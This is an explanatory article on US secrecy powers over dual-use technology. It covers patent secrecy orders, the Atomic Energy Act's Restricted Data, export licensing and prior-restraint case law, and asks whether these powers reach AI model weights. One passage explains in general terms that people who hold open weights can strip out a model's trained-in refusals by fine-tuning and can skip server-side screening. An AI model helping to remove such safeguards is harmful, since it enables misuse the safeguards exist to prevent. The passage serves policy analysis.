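# Government secrecy powers over dual-use technology and whether they reach AI model weights

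## What secrecy powers are and what model weights are

Secrecy powers are the laws and orders a government uses to keep information from the public. Most of them cover what the government itself knows, such as its war plans, spies and negotiating positions. A smaller number also cover technical knowledge that private people developed without using state secrets, for example in a company or university. These matter most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses, because a publication that helps an industry may also help an enemy. They raise the question of when a government may forbid people to publish technical knowledge they produced themselves.

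The question now extends to artificial intelligence, where a developer may want to publish a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and the necessary hardware can run the model. Whether an existing secrecy power covers such a file depends on how that power works and on how American courts treat orders not to publish.

### Four kinds of power

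The most familiar power is classification, which lets officials mark the government's own information as secret. For example, once an authorised official stamps "Secret" on an Air Force analyst's memo about the range of a new missile, the analyst may not discuss it with a neighbour. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Officials therefore cannot use this power on a discovery that a chemist makes in a private laboratory without a government contract. Presidents, not Congress, write nearly all of these rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification.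 Here's Where to Start* noted in September 2026 that nuclear weapons information remains the main exception.

Patent law lets the U.S. government keep some private inventions secret. A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for some years in exchange for explaining the invention to the public, so applying for one is a step toward publication. Suppose an engineer designs a better radio antenna in her garage and applies for a patent. If a defence agency judges that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents can issue a secrecy order under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. The order withholds the patent and forbids her to disclose her design. The statute expressly covers inventions like hers, in which the government has no property interest.

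Some laws make a whole subject secret, whoever writes about it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act does this through a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. If a retired physics teacher worked out a bomb component at home from library books, his notes would be "born classified", according to Quist in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, meaning they would fall into the category as he wrote them, without any official act. He could have the idea, but the Act would forbid him to share it with anyone without authorisation. Quist adds that a person could even lose the right to possess what he wrote.

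Export licensing depends on who receives the knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main American licensing system for dual-use items. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries. Emailing a drawing can count as an export, just as shipping goods can. The rules also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled machine-tool drawings to a colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. The regulations exclude technology and software already made available to the public without restriction, and this exclusion has large consequences for model weights.

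### Prior restraint

A government can punish an author after publication, as with a libel verdict, or forbid publication in advance, as with a court injunction against printing an article. American lawyers call an advance ban a prior restraint. US courts treat prior restraints with far more suspicion than later punishment, a rule that goes back to the Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931).

A 1925 Minnesota law let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that had run nine issues in the autumn of 1927. The paper claimed, among other things, that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging and that the police chief shared in the graft. The state court permanently barred the publishers from producing a paper of that kind. A publisher could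 avoid such an order only by convincing a judge that the charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. The Supreme Court called this the essence of censorship and struck the law down. Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms* gives the vote as five to four.

Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, relied on the English jurist William Blackstone's old distinction between censoring the press before it publishes and holding it liable afterward. Freedom of the press ruled out only the first, so the officials whom the paper attacked could still sue for libel. Hughes also allowed exceptions to the rule against censorship. In wartime, he wrote, no one would question that a government might stop the publication of troopship sailing dates or of the number and location of troops. He also allowed restraints on obscenity and on incitement to violence. The troopship became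 the standard example of a permissible restraint, but it is a narrow one because it involves a single fact that an enemy could use immediately and that puts lives at risk.

Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to widen the exception by asking the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing argument. It said that any system of prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not met its burden.

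That joint ruling is only a few short paragraphs long and sets no test for how much harm would justify stopping publication. The justices addressed that question in separate opinions, six concurring and three dissenting by the count in Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The government had proposed that a court should stop publication whenever it threatened "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, applied a stricter standard. He voted against the restraint because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Even for a temporary order, Justice Brennan required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event like endangering a troopship already at sea. He was willing to assume that this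 might cover, in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Black and Douglas thought the press could not be restrained at all.

These formulas differ from the government's mainly in how certain and immediate the harm must be. Stewart thought the executive was right about some of the documents, and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but both voted for the newspapers. Brennan complained that the government's whole case rested on what "could", "might" or "may" happen. A large harm that was merely likely, or that would come about indirectly, would therefore not have met either Stewart's formula or Brennan's. Neither formula had a majority behind it, though, so Stewart's should not be read as the whole Court's.

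The U.S. Supreme Court also did not say how much easier a statute would make it to get an injunction, a question that bears on every secrecy statute. The government had based its request on the president's own powers, without an Act of Congress, and several justices relied on that fact. White limited his vote to cases without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Marshall objected that Congress had considered giving the president such a power in 1917 and had declined, so judges should not supply it. Stewart wrote that if Congress did pass a specific law, courts would have to rule on its constitutionality. White added that newspapers might still face prosecution after printing, even on facts too weak for an injunction.

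Both disputes were also about news, one about corrupt officials and the other about the conduct of a war. The justices did not have to decide whether a wiring diagram or a computer file deserves the same protection as news reporting.

### Model weights

When someone uses a language model, software turns their text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the model's own stored numbers through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The stored numbers are the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training produces the weights, typically by starting from random values and shifting them slightly after each batch of examples to improve the predictions. For a large model, this takes enormous computing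 power. The finished file contains long tables of numbers rather than readable text, with labels that match each table to its place in the architecture.

Its size is easy to work out. For a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

Weights are also commonly stored at two bytes each, which doubles the file to two terabytes. Printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, the same weights would fill 200 million pages, but a pocket-sized portable drive can hold them. Downloading one terabyte takes a little more than two hours at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder than storing it because the weights normally have to sit in fast memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a terabyte needs thirteen chips, which is beyond most households but well within reach of a company, a university or anyone who rents servers.

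Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can log or block those requests, close an account, or change the model at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, and the developer may never learn who did. The term "open-weight" implies less openness than "open-source" does for ordinary software, since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Özcan and colleagues point out, but they can still use and alter it.

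A release of this kind is permanent in practice. If the developer deletes the original file, copies that others have downloaded still work, and anyone who has one can upload it again. The copies don't need to contact the developer to run, and the developer can't disable them remotely. Licence terms can forbid certain uses but are hard to enforce against strangers. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

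Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the developer's servers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. The rest are behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. They also note that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when they fine-tune it for a harmless task.

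### What the old laws did not foresee

Congress wrote the patent secrecy and atomic energy statutes in the 1940s and 1950s with documents in mind, such as a patent specification or a weapon drawing. Weights are like documents in that they are hard to keep secret once copies have leaked. Justice White observed in 1971 that many unauthorised people already had the Pentagon Papers and that an injunction could probably do little more to protect them.

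Other features of weights are new. Laws such as the Atomic Energy Act sort information by subject, but weights have no particular subject. The same file may be used to draft a letter, correct a program and answer a question about a virus, and its developer learns what it can do largely by testing it after training. An official who objects to a magazine article can ask for certain sentences to be removed, but this isn't possible with weights, which are a table of perhaps a trillion numbers.

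Weights also resemble both a description and a working device. A person can copy them like a weapon drawing. But a drawing is useless without someone who can read it and a workshop to build from it, while suitable hardware can run weights directly.

The old procedures are also poorly suited to the way developers release model weights. A patent secrecy order begins with a patent application, which developers don't need to file to put weights online. An export licence requires a recipient and a destination, but uploading weights makes them available to every country at once.

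A censor who reads a manuscript knows what the public will read, but an official who reviews a model before release sees only its first version. Other people can retrain the model the day after its release to behave in ways the official never tested.

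## Patent secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

Congress first authorized patent secrecy in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Commissioner of Patents could order an invention kept secret, and withhold the patent until the war ended, if publishing the invention might help the enemy or endanger the war effort. An inventor who obeyed and offered the invention to the government could later sue for payment if the government used it.

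Congress revived the power in July 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, and dropped the requirement that the country be at war. A year later it added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Duke University economist Daniel Gross estimates that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications. According to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), reviewers from four agencies looked at each sensitive application, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. After the war the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

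Congress passed a permanent statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, because the wartime laws were about to lapse as the United States signed a peace treaty with Japan. The Act became law in February 1952. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Congress never explained why a country at peace should keep private inventions secret. Instead, it let orders last until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950. That emergency continued for decades after the Korean War, and agencies could leave orders in force without review until March 1979.

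### How an order works

The Act is now sections 181 to 188 of the patent title of the U.S. Code. To patent the radio antenna she designed in her garage, the engineer in the earlier example must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build it. A group at the Patent Office screens her application against a list of sensitive technologies. The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, meaning it owns all or part of the rights.

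When the government has no property interest in an invention, a secrecy order requires two judgments under 35 U.S.C. § 181. First, the Commissioner of Patents must judge that publishing the application or granting the patent "might" be detrimental to national security. The Commissioner then lets the Defense Department and other defense agencies inspect the application. If one of them concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue the order. A House committee compared the Patent Office's role to waiting on tables. The office could do little to resist a request except point out that someone had already published the invention.

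The standard is lower if the government has a property interest in the invention. If the head of the agency with that interest tells the Commissioner that publication "might" be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue the order.

Unlike the rules on classification, neither standard requires an official to describe the expected damage. The House Committee on Government Operations called the standard for an order "subjective and absolute". It also found that the Defense Department had delegated these decisions far down its military and civilian ranks.

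An order lasts up to one year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times by finding that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war, an order lasts until one year after the fighting ends, and during a national emergency declared by the president, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

The engineer can ask the government to lift the order and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, thinks such requests are unlikely to succeed because the applicant may not know why the agency chose her invention. The House committee also objected that Patent Office rules made inventors argue first with the agency that had asked for the order, a step Congress had removed from the bill in 1951. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a particular order was justified.

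If the engineer discloses the antenna anyway, the Commissioner can declare the invention abandoned. The engineer then loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention. Wilful disclosure is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as in 1941. The prohibition covers material information about the invention as well as the invention itself.

The Patent Office told the House committee that a secrecy order covers the subject matter of an application and continues even if the applicant abandons the application. The committee thought this contradicted the defence agencies' argument, made when inventors asked for compensation, that an invention had no recognisable value until the Patent Office had found it patentable.

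An inventor can't avoid the secrecy system by applying abroad first. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires a licence to file a foreign application on an invention made in the United States. If six months pass after a domestic filing without a secrecy order, the law treats the licence as granted. An inventor who files abroad without a licence can lose the American patent. Several other countries have their own patent secrecy laws.

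The Patent Office can issue three types of secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The mildest covers unclassified technology with military uses. It lets the owner share the invention within export rules and apply for patents in certain friendly countries. A second lets companies with a Defense Department security agreement share classified material under the usual safeguards. The third, a general order, forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent.

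Inventors cannot look up which technologies the government screens for, because the current list is classified. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, obtained the 1971 version through a freedom of information request. It included chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable rafts and computer-aided design. Applications involving a listed technology might be sent to a defence agency for review, but did not necessarily receive a secrecy order. The government later released a 2009 version with almost everything blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether the list now includes methods for training AI models.

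### How many orders there are

At the end of fiscal 2016, 5,680 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Most covered work by government laboratories, contractors or others with government funding. The rest included what officials call "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in.

The table combines that figure with counts for other years from the Federation of American Scientists (2013, 2017). The figures for 2020 to 2024 are averages that Nestor calculated from the federation's data. The 2025 figures come from the transcript of *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, and are less reliable than the others.

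| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | — | 21 | 21 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2020–2024, yearly average | 6,115 | — | — | 15 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | — | — | 18 |

The total grows because agencies renew most existing orders. In fiscal 2017, for example, the Patent Office issued 132 orders and lifted 28. If the 2025 figure is right, more orders are in force now than at the end of 1958, when the House committee's count was 6,149.

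Private inventors received about 40 percent of the new orders in 2016 and 30 percent in 2017, but later figures suggest that orders to private inventors have become rarer. Any one applicant's risk is very small. The Patent Office issued 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015 while receiving 5.8 million applications, or about one order for every 5,000 applications.

Some orders outlast the reason for them. In 1963 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation of Michigan made for the F-111 military aircraft. The tiles were also classified, and by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap waiting to be destroyed. Conductron told the Air Force that the material also had commercial uses, but that the company couldn't tell most engineers it existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because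 the technology had advanced, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

### Compensation and the courts

Unlike the wartime laws, the 1951 Act let inventors seek compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order itself, even if the government never used the invention. Inventors can apply once the Patent Office finds that it would grant a patent if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

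In practice, few inventors received compensation. The Defense Department told the House committee that it had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. It had denied ten, settled three before any lawsuit and settled five during litigation. The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

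Part of the difficulty is proving a loss. Defence agencies have argued that an order causes no damage if the inventor meant to sell only to the military and the military didn't buy. An inventor who planned to sell to civilians has to estimate the sales that the order prevented.

Large companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph's patent application for a radar invention was under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945. In 1961 the military paid the company $1 million for past claims and agreed to a twelve-year licence worth up to $2.9 million more. General Electric received $1.275 million in 1977 over another radar invention, including $875,000 for future use. Both settlements also covered the government's use of the inventions and infringement of the later patents, so the sums are a poor measure of compensation for secrecy alone.

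In 2014 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a couple who were private inventors, sued the Air Force over secrecy orders on their invention. They asked for compensation and argued that the Act violated the First Amendment because it barred them from describing the invention to potential customers. The government had lifted the orders by the time the judge ruled in September 2015, so the judge dismissed the constitutional claim, finding that the couple were complaining of a past injury and no longer had standing. In December 2015 the government settled the compensation claim for $63,000.

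The ruling left the Act's constitutionality undecided. Later challenges could also go undecided, because a case takes months or years and the government can end the dispute by lifting the order before a judge rules. It had already lifted two disputed orders in 1978, on inventions by the cryptographers George Davida and Carl Nicolai. Nestor proposes that inventors keep their right to bring a First Amendment claim after an order ends.

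If a court did reach the question, the Act would be hard to defend under Justice Stewart's formula in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which requires proof that disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An agency head's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental" falls far short of that. The government could answer that Congress has passed a specific statute here, which it had not done in the Pentagon Papers case, and that the inventor chose to apply for a patent. The second argument is weaker than it looks because the inventor remains silenced even after giving up the application.

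### What secrecy did to invention

A secrecy order can harm its recipient, who may be unable to sell or license the invention. It can also harm other inventors, who can't build on work they have never seen. Economists have used patent records to measure both effects.

Gross used wartime records to identify 8,475 patent applications placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War, about three quarters of the likely total. Of these, he found 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. He then compared patent owners' activity before and after the war according to how many of their wartime applications the government had made secret.

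Owners whose applications had often been made secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field. Gross estimates that going from no secret applications in a field to only secret ones lowered the chance of filing any patent there in 1946–1950 by 27 percentage points, or about half that for an owner with orders on half its applications. The full effect was still 25 points in the late 1950s. For owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war, it was 67 points in the first five years. Contractors of the government's wartime research office showed no clear decline, perhaps because they still had a customer for secret work.

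Gross used the mass cancellation of 1945 to test how secrecy affected other inventors. An application filed in 1940 could have spent five years under an order, while one filed in mid-1945 spent only a few months. He compared how often later patents cited secret patents and ordinary patents from the same field and year. Citations are a rough sign that later inventors worked on something closely related.

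Among patents whose owners had no wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940, relative to ordinary patents. The 1940 patents had been kept secret longer, so longer secrecy appears to have reduced later work. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the original ideas.

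He also looked for lost sales at Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. Its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues included almost none of the chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, compared with about a tenth of similar terms from ordinary patents. This difference had disappeared by 1949.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles in other patents and millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents were used no more than words from ordinary patents until 1945, when use of the words from secret patents jumped. This is good evidence that the orders limited publication, but it doesn't show whether foreign spies learned of the inventions in other ways.

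Patent records are also an imperfect measure of how much the orders harmed invention, because a company that stopped filing patents may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because large firms can make that switch more easily, yet small owners reacted more. He also could not determine the effect on American invention as a whole. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

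*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines peacetime secrecy orders, using 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose orders were later lifted. The orders lasted about four years on average, and the longest lasted 23.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older public patents on which the secret inventions had built. Suppose two public patents on radar antennas have each received three citations. One inventor improves on the first antenna, and the government makes the improvement secret. Another inventor improves on the second and publishes. If published improvements lead to more work along the same line, the second antenna's patent should collect more citations from then on.

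De Rassenfosse and his co-authors matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with public patents by field, filing year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and number of earlier citations. For orders longer than three years, this gave them 505 secret patents and 1,244 public ones. While the orders were in force, the secret patents received 1.35 fewer citations on average. The researchers report this as a 41 percent reduction from the two groups' combined average of 3.31, but it is about 36 percent against the public group's average of 3.72. A statistical model better suited to counts gave a 29 percent reduction. The effect is large in each case, but its exact size depends on the method.

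The gap did not close in the five years after the secret patents appeared. The researchers also checked orders shorter than one year, which should have had no effect because the Patent Office then published nothing until it granted a patent, and that usually took more than a year. They found no significant effect. Citations from companies without Defense Department contracts also fell, which makes it less likely that defence firms had simply stopped filing patents.

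Matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups, and the sample leaves out inventions that are still secret. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to secrecy that companies choose. This limits how well the findings apply to AI developers, many of whom already keep their training methods as trade secrets.

In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions. Companies and lawyers' associations objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the American patent system. The Act still allows secrecy orders only on national security grounds.

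### The Act applied to AI

No reported case settles how the Act applies to an AI model, but its text gives fairly clear answers for some situations.

Suppose a private laboratory applies for a patent on a training method that produces the same model with a tenth of the computing power. If the Patent Office refers the application to the Defense Department and the department finds that publication would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy. The laboratory then can't publish a paper on the method or explain it at a conference, even if it abandons the application. The Act clearly covers this situation, though a court might later decide that the order violates the First Amendment.

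It's less clear whether the laboratory could still release a model it had trained with the method. The order covers the method, and the weights do not normally show how the model was trained. A Navy patent lawyer drew a similar distinction in 1950 about a secret ship paint. He said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time, whereas they could learn everything from the patent application. By that reasoning, releasing the weights would not disclose the method.

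The government could reply that the Act also forbids disclosing material information about an invention. This argument would be stronger if experts could infer the method from the weights, or if the application described the trained model as part of the invention. A laboratory under a secrecy order would take a serious risk by publishing the weights without permission.

The Act also gives the government no way to stop a competitor from publishing the same method if the competitor discovers it independently, knows nothing of the order and never applies for a patent. The first laboratory could itself publish before it applies, because American patent law generally gives inventors a year after their own publication to file. The Commissioner could still issue an order after that, but the method would already be public. Nestor argues that the 2013 reforms widened this gap in the secrecy system.

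If the laboratory uploads the weights without applying for a patent, the Commissioner can't issue a secrecy order, even if the Defense Department is certain that the weights are dangerous. Section 181 concerns disclosure "by the publication of an application or by the granting of a patent". The Commissioner must have an application before he can show it to the defence agencies, and the order goes to the applicant. No provision lets an official require an inventor to apply, and the laboratory has little reason to want a patent, since it is giving up control of the copies.

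The rule on foreign filing doesn't cover uploading model weights to a foreign server, because it only requires a licence to apply for a patent in another country. The criminal penalty doesn't apply either, because it depends on an existing secrecy order.

A third laboratory develops its model with government money. If it applies for a patent, the first issue is whether the funding gives the government a property interest in the invention. Full or partial ownership counts, but research contracts often give the government only a non-exclusive licence, a right to use the invention that others may also hold. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked in 1951 whether such a licence was enough, and the House committee found in 1980 that neither Congress nor the courts had clearly answered the question. If it is enough, the funding agency can obtain an order because publication "might" be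 detrimental. If not, the defence agencies review the application under the stricter standard, as they would a private one.

If the funded laboratory uploads its weights without applying for a patent, the Act doesn't stop it, even if the government owns the invention, because section 181 requires a patent application. The government would have to rely on other powers. It might have a contract that lets officials review publications, or it might classify work produced for it. Some funding contracts also require researchers to report inventions and let the agency take ownership and apply for a patent itself. The agency could then obtain a secrecy order, but only before the laboratory released the weights.

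## Nuclear weapon design and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act can reach people who never apply for a patent. It restricts information about the making and use of nuclear weapons and materials, and lets the government ask a court to stop anyone who is about to disclose restricted information. According to Quist, the government has gone to court over this only once against a private party who refused to comply, when it sued the magazine The Progressive in 1979.

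Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, not the government. In 1940, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, American scientists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement and got it wrong, so they spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water to use instead. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

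But withholding publication also drew attention to the work. The House Committee on Government Operations recounts that a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed in early 1942 that American and British journals had stopped printing anything on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first version of the Atomic Energy Act in December 1945. It would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". The drafters found it hard to draw a line between the two, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. Congress then chose much tighter control, and the final Act created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on nearly the same nuclear subjects as it does today. Information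 left the category only if the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, decided that publishing it would not adversely affect the country's defence and security.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely so that private companies could build power reactors. It added the "design" of weapons to the definition but made information easier to release. The Commission now had to declassify whatever it judged could be published without "undue risk", which allowed some risk. The Defense Department must also agree before information mainly about the military use of weapons is declassified, and the president settles any dispute. The two agencies can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, it stays secret, but soldiers can read it with an ordinary military clearance. The Energy Department later inherited the Commission's powers over information.

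Declassification can apply to a whole subject as well as to a document. The Commission's general manager told Congress in 1956 that once the Commission had declassified a subject, later work on it was unrestricted from the start. But the Energy Department's 1998 rules allow officials to restrict new information in a declassified subject if that information has not already spread widely.

The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies, and it applies whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. The U.S.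 Code sets a separate fine of up to $12,500 for officials, contractors and licensees who pass Restricted Data to someone without authorisation.

If the responsible agency believes that someone "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure occurs.

The 1954 Act required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission or file a patent application within 90 days, whereas under ordinary patent secrecy inventors could choose whether to come forward.

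### Whether Congress meant to cover private work

The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act. The "born secret" reading is based on the words "all data", with no exception for private work, and on the fact that the Act contains a procedure for releasing information but none for making it secret. Quist concludes that officials have the power to declassify Restricted Data but not to decide that something is Restricted Data.

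The Commission's lawyers saw early on that this might mean censoring people who had nothing to do with the government. They consulted the Justice Department, and in 1947 the Attorney General replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, government-sponsored or not. But he admitted this reading was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words, such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to the congressional committee in charge, which did nothing.

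Critics of the Act in the 1950s also assumed that it covered everything. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York lawyers' committee in 1953, told Congress that all atomic data was in effect "born secret". He wanted it "born free", with exceptions for weapons and for anything the Commission could show to be dangerous. An expert panel recommended in 1956 that only weapons information should be secret from birth. Congress heard Ruebhausen's complaint before it passed the 1954 Act, which left the definition of Restricted Data nearly unchanged. This suggests that Congress accepted a broad reading. But the complaints were mostly about companies that wanted to build reactors. The legal scholars Edgar and Schmidt searched the Act's history and found nothing on whether publishing an article counts as communicating Restricted Data.

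The government avoided a court test for three decades because private parties did as it asked. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did.

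### The magazine and the government

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, worked on the hydrogen bomb article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay by Zhang and Henderson from Princeton University's technology policy centre, says he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined what they told him with other public material. He argued that citizens needed such information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the secrecy system was oppressive and did not work.

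According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the manuscript to the Energy Department on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical facts. Two days later, the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and to ask the magazine not to print it. On 2 March, an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret portions so the rest could be published. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish the article unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, temporarily barred publication.

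The government argued that the Act covered Morland's article because of its subject, and that even his own original work could be "classified at birth". It did not accuse him of stealing documents or seeing classified ones. It conceded that some of his facts were already public, but said the danger came from explaining together several ideas that nobody had published together. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, gave a statement for the government. He said the public literature did not contain the design concepts in Morland's manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them.

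The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same information, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the supposed harm was guesswork in a country at peace. It also argued that the Act did not authorise the injunction, because the Act was not the express and limited law Justice White had in mind in the Pentagon Papers case. The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, but does not mention publishing. The magazine said the Act was also hardly limited, since it bans disclosing all information on the subject, whatever its origin, unless officials have released it.

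The magazine's other constitutional objection was that ordinary people cannot know what the law forbids. To know whether a fact is Restricted Data, a writer needs to know what the government has declassified. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, had told Congress in the 1950s that nobody outside the Commission's declassification office knew this with certainty.

### The injunction

Warren sided with the government on 26 March. He identified ideas in the article that were vital to the bomb's operation and that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill. A writer has to recognise which published facts matter, ask the right questions and make the right guesses, so the finished article can reveal more than its sources do separately.

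Warren thought that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some false starts. He did not think it would let someone build one in a basement, because that would take a large industry and many scientists. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as evidence against the claim that the information was easy to get.

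Warren mainly argued that wrongly allowing the article would be worse than wrongly stopping it. If he wrongly stopped it, he would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but people can later correct a judge's error or repeal a bad law. If he wrongly allowed it, he wrote, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, the classic exception to the rule against prior restraint. He also thought the injunction would do very little harm to public debate, because people could argue about nuclear policy without the technical details.

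This argument leaves out probability. Almost any restraint looks justified if a judge compares the certain loss of one article with the possible loss of everyone's life. The case for restraint depends on how much the article raised the chance of a nuclear war, which Warren did not try to estimate.

His treatment of the Pentagon Papers case is also open to question. He distinguished it because the papers were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and there was no specific statute. The lack of a statute was a real difference, but several justices, including White, had expected publication to cause more than embarrassment.

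Warren also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without any statute, because of the "likelihood of direct, immediate and irreparable injury". He cited Justice Stewart, but Stewart had asked whether disclosure would *surely* cause such damage. In his formal findings, Warren did state that publication "will result" in it. But the damage he had in mind, other countries building hydrogen bombs sooner, depended on decisions by foreign governments and would probably take years.

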